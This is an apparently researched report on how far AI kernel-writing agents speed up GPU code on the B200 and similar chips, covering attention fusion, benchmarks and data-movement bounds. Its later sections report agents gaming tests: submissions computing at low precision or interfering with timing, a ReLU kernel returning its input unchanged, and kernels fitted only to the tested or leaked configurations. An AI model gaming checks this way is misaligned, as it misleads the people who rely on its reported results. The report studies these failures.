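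In BF16, each N × N matrix takes up 2N² bytes. Standard attention writes two of them and reads both back, which moves 8N² bytes. The two multiplications take 4N²d operations:

> unfused attention: 4N²d / 8N² = d/2 operations per byte

At a head dimension of 128, attention's arithmetic intensity is 64 FLOPs per byte, far below the B200's ridge point of 281. Memory bandwidth therefore limits attention to 512 TFLOPS, about 23 percent of the chip's peak, however well engineers tune each step.

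A fused kernel keeps the scores and weights on the chip. Ideally it reads each input once and writes the output once, which moves only 8Nd bytes:

> ideally fused attention: 4N²d / 8Nd = N/2 operations per byte

For 4,096 tokens that is 2,048. The time spent moving data falls from 17 microseconds to 0.5, while the arithmetic still takes 3.8. Arithmetic becomes the limit, and the maximum possible speed rises by a factor of 4.4.

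These figures are idealized. The unfused count leaves out the inputs and the output, which would add 3 percent, and it assumes the scores and weights go to HBM. The shared cache could hold some of them for a single head, but a model usually processes many heads and texts at once. Both counts ignore the time softmax takes.

The value of fusion also depends on the chip. Dao and colleagues give the A100's bandwidth as 1.5 to 2.0 TB/s, so unfused attention could reach 31 to 41 percent of its peak, and fusion could make attention at most 2.4 to 3.3 times as fast. Fusion became more valuable on the B200 because arithmetic had sped up more than memory. On Rubin, whose BF16 ridge is lower, the maximum speedup would fall back to 2.8 times.

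Attention is harder to fuse than elementwise steps because softmax divides each weight by a sum over the whole row, and a tile contains only part of the row. FlashAttention handles this with online softmax, which keeps a running sum for each row alongside the running maximum described earlier. Suppose the first tile contains scores of 1 and 3. The maximum is 3 and the sum is e⁻² + e⁰ = 1.135. If the next tile contains a 5, the kernel multiplies the old sum by e³⁻⁵ = 0.135 and adds e⁰, which gives 1.154, the same as computing e⁻⁴ + e⁻² + e⁰ directly.

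In training, FlashAttention also recomputes the scores during the backward pass instead of storing them. Dao and colleagues tested this on an A100, using the dimensions of GPT-2 medium, a small language model. The amount of arithmetic rose by 13 percent, but memory traffic fell from 40.3 GB to 4.4 GB and running time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds.

Real kernels fall short of an intensity of N/2 on long texts because the keys and values don't fit in a processing unit's fast memory, and the kernel has to read them again for each group of queries. Dao and colleagues show that FlashAttention's memory traffic grows in proportion to N²d²/M, where M is the size of the on-chip memory. Dividing the number of operations by this traffic gives an intensity proportional to M/d, which doesn't grow with the length of the text.

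A kernel that handles 256 queries at a time does 256 operations per byte of keys and values, slightly below the B200's ridge. Stashuk and colleagues pair thread blocks to cover 512 queries, which doubles the operations per byte. The shared cache can also supply some of the repeated reads. When they profiled an earlier version of their backward pass, HBM was active only 3 percent of the time, so cutting memory traffic further would hardly speed up a kernel like that.

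### How much the output changes

Fusion alone is exact, since keeping a score on the chip doesn't change its value. Skipping work whose result is already known is also exact. For example, in causal attention, Stashuk and colleagues skip half-tiles in which every weight is zero, which removes 10 percent of the forward pass's matrix products at 1,024 tokens and 3 percent at 4,096.

Other reformulations do the arithmetic differently but would give the same result if computers did not round. Examples include online softmax, the conditional rescaling of Zadouri and colleagues, and the fixed constant that Stashuk and colleagues subtract from the scores. They credit the idea of subtracting a constant to FlashDecoding++, an earlier method for generating text.

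A fixed constant has to suit the scores, because if a score exceeds it by more than about 88, the exponential is too large for a BF16 or 32-bit number. For causal attention, one version of the kernel therefore takes the constant from each row's first tile, checks the results and recomputes any tile that fails. Stashuk and colleagues also save work in the dense backward pass, which would normally scale each of N² weights by its row's total. They instead scale the incoming gradient, which has only Nd numbers, 64 times fewer at 8,192 tokens.

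*D2K-Bench* (Li, Jiang et al., 2026) describes a larger saving in Muon, an optimizer that puts each gradient matrix through five polynomial steps before updating the model. The direct method multiplies with the large rectangular matrix twice in every step, ten times in all. Each step amounts to multiplying that matrix by a smaller square one, so the expert design combines the square matrices first and needs only four of the large multiplications. It also computes half of each symmetric product and mirrors the rest. For a matrix of 4,096 by 11,008, these changes cut the arithmetic roughly in half. Because rounding errors build up in the combined matrices, the design applies them to the large matrix after the second step and starts a new combination for the remaining three.

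Changing the model itself changes the function it computes, so somebody has to train a model with the change and check its quality. Sparse attention skips most pairs of tokens. Linear attention replaces softmax with a formula that requires compute in proportion to the length of the text. Dao and colleagues compared several variants on Long Range Arena, a set of tasks with inputs of about 1,000 to 4,000 tokens.

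| Attention | Average accuracy (%) | Speed relative to standard |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 59.3 | 1.0 |
| FlashAttention | 59.8 | 2.4 |
| Block-sparse FlashAttention | 59.6 | 2.8 |
| Linear attention | 59.6 | 2.3 |
| Linformer (low-rank) | 54.9 | 2.5 |

Standard attention and FlashAttention compute the same function, so the half-point difference in their accuracy is noise. Given that much noise, block-sparse and linear attention lost no detectable accuracy, while Linformer lost more than four points. Linear attention needs much less arithmetic on long texts, yet it ran no faster here than exact FlashAttention. Dao and colleagues argue that many approximate methods reduced arithmetic but did not address memory traffic.

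### Latent attention in decoding

Decoding, in which a model generates text one token at a time, has much lower intensity. For each stored token, a head reads one key and one value, which take 4d bytes in BF16, and does 4d operations. The intensity is therefore 1 operation per byte, which limits attention on the B200 to 0.4 percent of peak. Fusion barely helps, because the kernel already reads each key and value only once and the scores take little space. Larger batches don't help either, because each text has its own keys and values.

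If eight heads share the same stored keys and values, the intensity rises to 8. *Not All Attention Is Equal* notes that this sharing adds to FlashAttention's savings because there is less data to move.

Latent attention stores one compressed vector per token for all the heads. The kernel doesn't have to expand this vector into separate keys and values. Matrix multiplication allows regrouping, so the kernel can fold the expansion into each head's query and output, and the vector then serves as both key and value. With h heads and a vector of c numbers, each stored token takes 2c bytes and 4hc operations:

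> latent attention in decoding: 4hc / 2c = 2h operations per byte

With 128 heads, the kernel does 256 operations per byte read, close to the B200's ridge. If each head has a dimension of 128 and the compressed vector has 512 numbers, the kernel does four times as much arithmetic per stored token as ordinary attention but reads 1/64 as many bytes, and the shortest possible time falls 64-fold. Compared with a model in which groups of eight heads share keys and values, it falls eightfold. This calculation leaves out the folding itself and the positional information that real models store separately.

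Tuning the old kernel could not produce this gain, because the model has to be trained to work with compressed vectors. Latent attention also creates new kernel work, and Lin and colleagues list it among the new operations that need specialized kernels.

### Where the limits are

In 1981, Hong and Kung published the first general method for proving how much data a computation has to move, according to *Automated Derivation of Parametric Data Movement Lower Bounds for Affine Programs* (2019). Their lower bounds hold for every valid order of a fixed set of operations. Early results gave only growth rates, without the constant factors needed for a roofline.

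*Mind the Gap*, by Huang, Tsai and colleagues, calculates such limits for matrix operations with a method called Orojenesis. The method models a chip as a single buffer next to a large memory, tries every way of tiling the computation, and records the least data that must move between the two for each buffer size. No tiling, schedule or fusion of the same operations can move less data than this on a real chip with that much storage.

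These limits are tighter than the ideal of moving each number once. When an A100 multiplied matrices of about 4,000 by 4,000, it moved 6.5 times as much data to and from HBM as that ideal, partly because its on-chip memory was too small for full reuse. Huang and colleagues found that fusion could cut traffic by up to a factor of 5.6 for a language model with 6.7 billion parameters, but this would require a 320 MB buffer, eight times the size of the A100's shared cache.

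The proof for attention leaves open whether a better algorithm exists for real chips, whose on-chip memory is much smaller than the inputs. Dao and colleagues show that no exact algorithm can improve on the N²d²/M growth rate at every memory size. They prove this using a memory about as large as the inputs, where the formula reduces to Nd, the growth rate for reading the inputs once.

Algebra that changes the operations can also beat a bound on data movement derived for a fixed set of operations. Lin and colleagues derive their speed-of-light bound from a reference program, and if a kernel beats it, they check for cheating or an error in the bound. On Muon, reformulated kernels can run faster than the bound derived from the direct method. This pushed some scores above one and others below zero, so Li and colleagues left that score out of their results. Lin and colleagues acknowledge a related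 gap in their tool. It uses the shapes of matrices but not the numbers in them, so it would miss the shortcut for a diagonal matrix.

No comparable bound is known for changes to the model. The practical limit is quality, and nobody has proved how little computation a model of a given quality needs, so researchers have to find out by training the model.

### Kernel work or algorithm research

Whether kernel gains recur depends partly on which of these changes count as kernel work. Huang and colleagues treat an algorithm as a list of tensor operations, and everything else, including tiling, scheduling and fusion, as a way of mapping it onto a chip. If kernel work means finding the best mapping, gains have a definite limit on each chip and will saturate. Li and colleagues include "high-level algorithmic insights" in kernel design. Under that definition the Muon saving counts as kernel work,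 and gains can continue for as long as people or AI systems find better algebra. If latent attention also counts, kernel work includes a source of gains with no known end.

The test that a new kernel has to pass is a practical place to draw the line between kernel work and research. A system like Jaber and Jaber's, which checks every kernel against a fixed reference, could fuse attention or restructure Muon, but it could not switch a model to latent attention, because the output would no longer match. Reformulations that are exact or differ only by rounding would then count as kernel work, and changes to the model would count as research. This definition seems the most useful for judging kernel-writing agents, because it matches what they can change without anyone retraining a model.

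Under this definition, the gains on any one operation will probably still shrink. Fusion raised attention's limit 4.4-fold on the B200, while the TLX kernel's changes added only about 7 percent to FlashAttention-4's speed. Large gains would have to come mainly from new operations or ones nobody has restructured yet. Model researchers keep introducing such operations. In 2022, Dao and colleagues complained that every new attention method needed its own low-level kernel, which took a lot of engineering and might not carry over to another GPU architecture.

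The choice of definition also matters for forecasts of effective compute, because counting latent attention as both a kernel gain and algorithmic progress would count the same gain twice.

### Whether agents can use and find such designs

Li and colleagues built D2K-Bench to measure how well AI agents turn expert designs into fast kernels. Its 26 tasks come from FlashAttention and from software that serves language models, such as vLLM and SGLang. In each case, experts had saved computation or memory traffic by changing the algorithm or the flow of data. Five models attempted every task twice on B200s without seeing the expert's code, once with only the task and once with a written explanation of the expert's design.

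In a separate run, each model wrote its own design without help. Another language model scored these designs against the expert's, giving credit for equivalent alternatives. The speeds below are relative to the expert kernels and include a penalty for failed tasks, which affected only GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.

| Model | Own design (out of 100) | Speed without the explanation | Speed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
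| GPT-6 Astra | 73 | 1.15 | 1.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| GLM-5.3 | 59 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Kimi K3 | 63 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

With the explanation, Claude Opus 4.8 nearly matched the experts, so a good agent can implement a design that somebody describes to it. Its unguided runs cost about $630 for all 26 tasks, or $24 per task, and its guided runs cost about $820. At those prices, a developer could afford to repeat the work for every new operation.

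GPT-6 Astra beat the expert kernels without help, but giving it the explanation made its kernels another 24 percent faster. Most of that gain came from the part about the algorithm. At least for Astra, finding the right reformulation was a bigger obstacle than writing the code.

Astra's lead over the experts is hard to interpret. Each expert kernel had to handle all the sizes in its task, while the agents could specialize for each size. The scoring model also gave Astra's unguided code only 68 out of 100 for implementing the expert's design. Astra's advantage therefore probably came from closer tuning or different ideas, but the benchmark doesn't show which.

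The results are weak evidence that agents can invent reformulations. Many of the expert designs were already public, so the models may have learned them in training. Even so, they sometimes missed the main idea. On Muon, Claude Opus 4.8's own plan updated the large matrix in all five steps and scored 39. With the explanation, it combined the square matrices as the experts had, and its kernel ran 1.66 times as fast as its unguided one. The guided kernel left out the restart that limits rounding errors but still passed the accuracy check, which used random matrices.

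## Tests of AI agents against hardware limits

In early 2025, language models matched PyTorch's speed on fewer than 20 percent of KernelBench problems. In February of that year, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured an average speedup of 1.81 times on a filtered set of the same problems.

Agents have become much stronger since then. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Amazon. In November 2026, its kernels ran an average of 4.4 times as fast as an optimized PyTorch baseline across 209 problems on the B200. The problems and baselines differ from METR's, so the two averages can't be compared directly. Neither average shows how much room for improvement remained. *SOLAR* (2026), which describes an NVIDIA tool for calculating speed-of-light bounds, puts the average headroom of PyTorch's default code on KernelBench at a factor of 4.3 for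 single operations and 54.6 for complete models. A speedup of 1.81 times would leave a factor of 2.4 even on the single operations.

### Scoring a kernel against its bound

Lin and colleagues built SOL-ExecBench to measure directly how much room kernels have left to improve. They extracted 7,400 pieces of computation from 124 AI models and kept 235 as public problems. The number formats range from 32-bit and BF16 down to NVFP4. About a third of the problems involve attention, and most come with 16 input sizes. Every kernel runs on a B200 GPU with the clock fixed at 1,500 MHz.

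For each input size, the score compares three running times:

> score = (baseline − bound) / ((kernel − bound) + (baseline − bound))

A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the bound scores 1. Suppose the baseline takes 100 microseconds and the bound is 50. A kernel that takes 60 scores 50 / (10 + 50), or 0.83, and could still run 1.2 times as fast. If the bound is 10 instead, a kernel that takes 28 also scores 0.83, or 90 / (18 + 90), but could still run 2.8 times as fast. So a kernel with a high score can still be much slower than the bound if the baseline was far slower than the bound.

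Speedup over PyTorch is a poor measure of how close a kernel is to the hardware limit. Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation between the two. A kernel can run ten times as fast as PyTorch and still take more than ten times the minimum possible time.

They first tested their own agents, which could use only PyTorch and standard Python packages. The median score was 0.732, with the plain PyTorch program as the baseline. The medians by category were 0.688 for single operations, 0.761 for fused blocks, 0.757 for FP8 and NVFP4 problems, and 0.789 for a set of inference kernels called FlashInfer-Bench. The checks rejected 14.5 percent of the agents' submissions for gaming the test, mostly by computing at too low a precision or interfering with the timing.

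The agents' best solutions then became the baseline for everyone else. A kernel that matches the old 0.732 solution now scores about 0.5, so the improvement from 0.732 to a later score of 0.82 is much larger than it looks.

### How much room the best kernels leave

On November 11, 2026, the Amazon system led three of the benchmark's four public leaderboards. *ForgeKernel* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that another system led the fourth at the end of October. The table takes the speed of a perfect kernel from the benchmark's website, and the last column divides that speed by the speed already reached.

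| Category | Problems | Best score | Speedup over baseline | Perfect kernel | Factor left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 94 | 0.823 | 4.0 | about 10 | 2.5 |
| Fused blocks | 82 | 0.819 | 3.6 | about 10 | 2.8 |
| FP8 and NVFP4 | 33 | 0.910 | 9.2 | about 38 | 4.1 |
| FlashInfer-Bench | 26 | 0.815 | 5.5 | about 29 | 5.2 |

The low-precision problems have the highest score but more room for further speedup than the first two categories, because their baseline was so slow. The last column is rough, since the website and the two teams may have averaged differently. As a check, a problem with the Amazon system's median score (0.856) and median speedup (3.78) would have room for a further speedup of about 2.3 times.

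Much of that headroom may be out of reach. This seemed to be true of dense attention on the B200, where the real headroom was several times smaller than the estimate based on the peak rate. Nobody has done the same cycle-by-cycle check for most of these 235 problems.

The average also covers very different cases. Qu and colleagues sped up 39 problems at least tenfold, one of them more than a thousandfold, but 21 problems sped up by less than 50% and two ended slower than the baseline. Plain matrix multiplication and related layers had the lowest average score, 0.77, compared with 0.89 for mixture-of-experts kernels. This may reflect a strong baseline rather than more room for improvement. PyTorch already calls NVIDIA's tuned library for matrix multiplication, so the baseline probably started near the bound, and a kernel has to close most of a small gap to score well.

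Progress on this benchmark has been fast. In April 2026, the coding-tool company Cursor and NVIDIA announced a 38 percent speedup from a system that worked on all 235 problems. Seven months later, the speedup was more than fourfold on 209 of them. NVIDIA may have updated the baseline in between, but the chip was the same, so better models and search methods must account for most of the difference.

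### How quickly the gains arrive

The Amazon system gives each problem a controlling language model and an archive of every correct kernel found so far. The controller picks a kernel from the archive, or asks for a new design, and assigns each free worker agent one change to try. The worker edits the code, compiles it and times it on a B200. Separate checks determine whether the output is correct. More than a thousand such sessions ran at once, all using Claude Opus 5.5.

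Most of the improvement came early. Each category achieved 73 to 85 percent of its score gain in the first 15 percent of the run. The first 2 percent of kernels tested produced 81 percent of the gain.

The score makes this slowdown look somewhat larger than it is, because it flattens near 1 while the speedup can keep rising. But the speedups also grow more slowly as the run goes on. One NVFP4 decoder layer reached 14 times the baseline's speed after 3 percent of the run and 25.4 times after 36 percent. The next 60 percent of the run raised it to 27.4 times, a gain of 8 percent.

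Qu and colleagues also compared their controller with a fixed search rule on 38 problems, with a day for each. The controller made 2.4 times as many correct attempts, and its kernels were 14 percent faster on average. With equal numbers of attempts, the two methods did about equally well, so the 14 percent gain came from making more attempts. The test used an earlier version of the system and ran each method only once, so the exact figure could easily change.

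Adding agents doesn't necessarily produce more attempts. At one point all the GPUs were reserved and other agents were queuing for them, yet the GPUs were busy only 13 percent of the time, mainly because each agent held one while compiling its code. Moving compilation elsewhere, along with several smaller fixes, raised the number of kernels tested per hour 3.6-fold. In terms of the lag model, the time needed to tune a new chip's kernels may depend more on how efficiently agents use the GPUs than on how many agents a company can afford.

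### Seven days on one attention kernel

A benchmark average is weak evidence of how much an agent can improve kernels that experts have already spent months on. *AVO* tests that case. An NVIDIA team gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 the source code of FlashAttention-4, manuals for the B200 and a program that checked and timed each attempt. The agent worked for seven days without human help, trying more than 500 approaches and keeping 40 versions.

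The best version reached 1,668 TFLOPS, or 74 percent of the B200's peak. It was up to 3.5 percent faster than NVIDIA's cuDNN and up to 10.5 percent faster than FlashAttention-4. For dense attention on shorter texts, the difference was within measurement noise. Over a wider range of 80 batch sizes, text lengths and masks, the average gain over FlashAttention-4 was 3 percent.

The improvement curve looks like a staircase. Speed stayed flat over several versions while the agent refined details, then jumped. The five largest jumps came at versions 8, 13, 20, 30 and 33, and the team measured three of them separately:

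| Version | Change | Gain, dense | Gain, causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Always computes the rescaling factor instead of first checking whether it is needed | 8.1% | 1.6% |
| 30 | Finishes one group's output while the other group's multiplication is still running | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| 33 | Moves registers from the softmax threads to threads that had run out | 2.1% | about 0 |

All three gains are measured against the agent's own previous version, so some may come only from fixing weaknesses the agent had introduced. None of the last seven versions brought a jump of this size. The NVIDIA team says the curves show diminishing returns and does not claim to have proved that the final kernel is optimal.

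The agent easily reused what it had learned. It took about 30 minutes to adapt the kernel to grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values, and achieved gains of up to 7.0 percent over cuDNN and 9.3 percent over FlashAttention-4. A person who had just spent a week on the first kernel might also have adapted it easily, but probably not in half an hour. This nearly eliminates the lag for a company waiting for a variant of an existing kernel.

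### When a plateau is a limit

As with compilers, a flat stretch can mean that the code is near its limit or that the search is stuck well below it.

Several searches stopped improving even though better results were possible. *KernelArc* (2026) reports that on one SOL-ExecBench problem, a single agent stalled at a score of 0.441, below the baseline, while several agents working together with different strategies reached 0.546. The much larger Amazon system later ended with a kernel for the same problem that was 4 percent slower than the baseline, perhaps because the system applied stricter precision rules. So the leading system's final result on a problem isn't always the best that agents have achieved.

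Optimization of the NVFP4 decoder layer got past one plateau through a much slower kernel. When the layer ran at 9.7 times the baseline's speed, the controller initiated a new attention design built on Blackwell's own instructions. The first attempt reached only 1.5 times the baseline. The second fixed a shortage of registers and reached 7.1 times, and the third combined the new attention with the best other code and reached 14.0 times. A system that kept only improvements would have discarded the new design. On about a third of all problems, the final kernel descended from one that was more than 10 percent slower than the best available at the time.

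In *AVO*, a supervising routine detects when the agent is repeating itself without making progress and suggests new directions. After a day of tuning, a kernel for generating text on the H100 took 18.4 microseconds with the routine and 34.6 without it. In another test, eight agents that shared their kernels every four hours achieved running times 4 to 13 percent shorter than the best of eight isolated agents.

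A speed-of-light bound helps separate these cases because it doesn't depend on the search. Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026) use it to decide when to stop in *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*. Once a kernel is close to its bound or has stopped improving, their scheduler shifts effort to problems with more room to improve. On 59 KernelBench problems, this cut the use of tokens (the units of text that developers pay for) by 19 to 43 percent while keeping at least 95 percent of the average speedup.

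KernelAgent, a system from Meta's PyTorch team, reached 89 percent of the roofline on an H100. A kernel at that level can speed up by at most a factor of 1.12, so a scheduler like this one would soon move the agents to other kernels. The gains continue only while there are other kernels left to improve.

### Heavily tuned and barely tuned kernels

In *JustGoal*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked a general-purpose coding agent to write a kernel for the B200 at least 1.2 times as fast as the existing one, without looking at that kernel's code. They gave it little beyond this target. The agent, which used mostly Claude Fable 5.1, built its own tests and beat the best open-source library on eight of ten operations.

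The table compares some of its results with those of *AVO*. Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention are recent forms of linear attention. Triangle attention comes from AlphaFold2, a model that predicts protein shapes. *AVO* tested Gated DeltaNet and triangle attention on the B300 and the other operations on the B200.

| Operation | Existing code | Agent | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, forward | cuDNN | AVO | up to 1.04 |
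| Attention, forward | FlashAttention-4 | AVO | up to 1.11 |
| Attention, forward | FlashAttention-4 | Goal-only | 0.77 |
| Attention, backward | FlashAttention-4 | Goal-only | 1.14 |
| Triangle attention | NVIDIA library | AVO | 1.05–1.06 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | Open-source library | Goal-only | 0.99 |
| FP8 mixture of experts | FlashInfer-Bench reference | AVO | 1.60 |
| FP8 mixture of experts | Open-source library | Goal-only | 1.79 |
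| Gated DeltaNet, forward | Open-source library | Goal-only | 2.34 |
| Gated DeltaNet, forward | Flash Linear Attention | AVO | up to 4.1 |

The agents gain much less on operations that experts have already worked hard to optimize, and this prior work matters more than the operation's age. AlphaFold2, which uses triangle attention, dates from 2021, a year before the original FlashAttention, but the agent gained only about 5 percent over the tuned library that NVIDIA maintains for that operation. Kimi Delta Attention is newer than Gated DeltaNet, yet the goal-only agent couldn't beat its library. A specialized agent's code ran 1.27 times as fast as that library, so further improvement was possible. A new operation seems to offer a large gain only if nobody releases good code along with it.

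The largest speedup, a factor of 4.1, also depends on the baseline and the input size. It was measured on the shortest texts tested, where the running time fell from 1.785 to 0.435 milliseconds.

ForgeKernel's results fit the same pattern. The system uses one agent to plan a kernel's structure and another to write the code. Its kernels were on average 1.6 percent faster than expert libraries in 22 comparisons. They were 39 percent faster than seven published kernels from other AI systems. But the small average gain over expert libraries is partly a result of the system's instructions, because Chen and colleagues told it to aim only for parity with those libraries and a run could end once it reached that target.

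When they let the system continue, using its own finished kernel as the new target, it usually found more:

| Operation | First result against expert code | Next round | Round after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet, forward | +82.6% | +9.5% | not run |
| Grouped-query attention, started without expert code | +22.8% | +5.0% | not run |
| Grouped-query attention, started from expert code | +0.3% | +9.9% | +4.2% |
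| Sparse attention, forward | −0.5% | +7.2% | not run |
| Gated DeltaNet, backward | +1.1% | +2.0% | not run |

Grouped-query attention ended about 15 percent ahead of the expert code on one path and 29 percent ahead on the other, so parity with the experts was not the limit there. The path that started without expert code did better, which may mean that expert code can keep the search close to its own structure. But each path was a single sequence of runs, and results vary a lot. In a separate test, the full system worked from an expert kernel for the forward pass of Gated DeltaNet and finished 1.5 percent slower than that kernel. The library or the input sizes may have differed, but the wide gap between this result and 82.6 percent is a good reason not to treat the latter as a fixed property of the operation.

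### Better models on the same code

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tests each new model by having it speed up the same program, which trains a small language model on an ordinary processor. The speedup was about 3 times in May 2025 and about 52 times in April 2026.

A speedup of 52 times means the starting code ran at less than 2 percent of the speed the hardware allowed. Well-tuned code, such as NVIDIA's matrix multiplication, has far less room for improvement. The test is therefore weak evidence of how much the same models could speed up code that experts have already tuned. It also doesn't use an accelerator, so it isn't direct evidence about GPU kernels.

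The two speedups also can't be multiplied together, because both models started from the original code. The later model repeated most of what the earlier one had done and achieved about 17 times the speedup. The extra speedup was already possible in May 2025, but the earlier model didn't find it.

A company that reruns its tuning with every new model could see gains year after year on the same chips and the same code. These gains would look recurring, but they would all use up the same finite headroom. That headroom can be large, as it was here, and the speedup alone doesn't show how much of it is left. On SOL-ExecBench, which has a bound, the best agents seem to have at most a factor of 2.5 to 5 left on average, and probably less in practice.

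### A result that would separate the two views

Both views can explain why agents gain little on tuned kernels and a lot on neglected ones. Someone who expects a one-off gain would say that the neglected kernels will also have little left to gain once agents have tuned them. Gated DeltaNet, for example, gained 83 percent in the first round and 9.5 percent in the next. Someone who expects recurring gains would answer that new operations keep appearing, and that Gated DeltaNet itself dates only from 2024. Chen and colleagues point out that each such operation needs separate kernels for forward and backward passes, for reading a prompt and generating text, and for different precisions. Neglected kernels could therefore appear as fast as agents tune them.

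Nearly all of these results come from the B200 and its close relatives, and tests on a single chip can't settle whether the gains recur. A more useful experiment would repeat the benchmark on the next generation of chips. Researchers would take the best B200 kernels, make only the changes needed to run them on the new chip, and measure how much faster agents could make them. They would also draw a new set of problems from the latest models and compare the code released with those models to what agents could write. If the gains were about as large as in 2026, tuning would produce recurring gains, though still a level effect in the lag model. If most of the old kernels carried over well and new models were released with good code, the gains would shrink toward zero.

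The B200 kernels give some reason to expect a large gap on a chip with different instructions. About 77 percent of the Amazon system's kernels mention matrix instructions that Blackwell introduced. If NVIDIA dropped those instructions from a later chip, as it dropped the H100's from Blackwell, that code would not run until it was rewritten. A chip that kept them might run the old kernels quite well.

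The experiment would have to keep the agent the same. If researchers used a 2026 model on the B200 and a better 2027 model on its successor, a large gain on the new chip might come from the model rather than the chip. Running both models on both chips would separate the two effects. It would also show whether the newer model could produce faster kernels on the B200 than the older one did.

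## Whether measured speedups hold outside the test

An experiment on whether gains recur would depend on its speedup figures, which can mislead in two ways. If the baseline is needlessly slow, there seems to be more room for improvement than there is, so gains seem further from running out. If an agent has fitted its kernel to the input sizes in the test, somebody has to tune it again when the sizes change. The second round then looks like a new gain, although it mostly repeats the first.

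### A baseline without Tensor Cores

KernelBench problems use 32-bit numbers, which PyTorch by default multiplies on the GPU's general cores. One line of code switches on TF32, a mode that rounds the inputs slightly and uses the Tensor Cores, making large multiplications up to eight times as fast. Suppose a multiplication takes 8 milliseconds by default and 1.2 with TF32, and the least time possible on the Tensor Cores is 1 millisecond. An agent that only turns on TF32 can claim a speedup of 6.7 times. A better kernel is needed only for the remaining factor of 1.2 in the apparent eightfold headroom.

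*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on an H200, with TF32 turned on in the baseline. Each model made five attempts at every problem without feedback, and the fastest correct kernel counted. The original test uses random inputs between 0 and 1. The paper also checked each kernel on hidden inputs, made by multiplying those numbers by 3, 0.01 and −1.

The best model, GPT-5.5, averaged a speedup of 1.43 times under the original rules and 0.88 under the new ones, which means its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average, although they were faster on 53 percent of the problems. On fused operations, the new baseline caused nearly all of the drop. On single operations, the hidden inputs alone lowered the average from 1.37 to 1.17. One of GPT-5.5's ReLU kernels measured a speedup of 374 times because it returned any input with the same shape as the test's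 unchanged, which gives the right answer only when no number is negative.

Twenty-eight percent of GPT-5.5's correct kernels used more peak memory than PyTorch. The extra memory can cancel a speedup in practice, because a server with less free memory can handle fewer texts at once.

The models produced some real gains. In BF16, where PyTorch uses Tensor Cores by default, GPT-5.5's kernels for fused operations were 1.63 times as fast as the baseline. But the baseline ran each operation separately, and PyTorch's own compiler, torch.compile, can also fuse operations.

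The study also provides little evidence about agents that revise their kernels using test results, like the top agents on SOL-ExecBench. The trade publication Diario TI points out that the study doesn't refute the results of CUDA Agent, one such system. CUDA Agent's developers report that it beat torch.compile on at least 92 percent of problems at every KernelBench level.

### Kernels that fit only the tested configurations

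Zhang and colleagues varied the values of the inputs but kept their shapes fixed, because writing a kernel for a known shape is a legitimate optimization. A company that runs the same shapes for months can benefit from it, but the speedup may not hold when the shapes change.

Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, tested whether speedups hold on new configurations. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 repeatedly revised scientific and cryptographic kernels for an Apple M1 Pro. A program kept a revision only if it scored better on a few known configurations. Gallego then timed each final kernel on a configuration the search had never used, such as a new size or a different kind of data.

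On the known configurations, 53 kernels were at least 5 percent faster than the starting code. Of these, 16 (30 percent) gave wrong results or gained less than 5 percent on the new configuration. The table shows some of these failures, with speeds relative to the starting code.

| Task | Model | Known configurations | New configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic sum check | Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.14 | 0.90 |
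| 3D Fourier transform | GPT-5.5 | 2.95 | 0.23 |
| Carry-less multiplication | Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.10 | 0.34 |
| Sorting into buckets | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.87 | 1.02 |
| 3D wave simulation | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.26 | 1.00 |

In nine of the 16 cases, the model had tuned only the code that the known configurations used. The Fourier transform, for example, had fast code for the tested sizes and a much slower method for all others. Two kernels gave wrong results, and three used a strategy that suited only the tested data or sizes. The last two, including the wave simulation, had no flaw in the optimized code. Their starting code was already near the hardware limit on the new configuration, so there was nothing to gain. Excluding those two, the failure rate is 26 percent.

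Four other kernels passed with code written specifically for the new configuration, which the task descriptions had revealed by mistake. Nobody had asked the models to game the test, but the loop rewarded speed only on the known configurations, so there was no penalty for neglecting the others.

The Fourier transform also shows how fitting a kernel to one input shape can look like a recurring gain. Suppose an agent tuned the kernel again for the new size, where it ran at 0.23 times the speed of the starting code, and raised that to 2.95 times, matching the speedup at the original size. The agent's record would show a second-round speedup of 2.95 / 0.23, or about 12.8 times. Yet the operation would be only 2.95 times as fast as before any tuning, and a more general kernel might have achieved that at both sizes in the first round.

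This problem is probably not limited to Apple chips. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) reports on 2,638 kernels that had passed an earlier check. Where the new tests applied, 18.1 percent of the kernels failed on a new shape and 23.6 percent gave wrong values on more varied inputs.

Models don't always fit their kernels to the input shapes, though. In *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026), they wrote much the same kernel whatever input size the prompt specified. The fitting may therefore come mainly from the search, which keeps whichever kernels run fastest on the sizes it measures.

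### Weighting kernels by their use in production

A simple average over problems gives a rare operation the same weight as one that takes up a third of a company's GPU time. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba, 2026) introduces Atrex-Bench, a benchmark of 30 operations in 440 shapes, built from records of inference clusters with more than 10,000 accelerators.

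An operation's weight depends on its share of each application's GPU time and on that application's share of the clusters' total hours. Suppose an application uses 60 percent of the hours, and attention takes 40 percent of its time when reading prompts and 20 percent when generating text. These average 30 percent, so the application adds 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 to attention's weight. Yang and colleagues add up each operation's contributions across applications, then rescale the weights to sum to 1. One attention operation has 36 percent of the total weight, and the top five operations have 64 percent.

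They tested six coding agents on an accelerator from a maker other than NVIDIA. The two best results were:

| Measure | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of roofline, median operation | 12.9% | 10.4% |
| Share of roofline, weighted | 10.7% | 5.9% |
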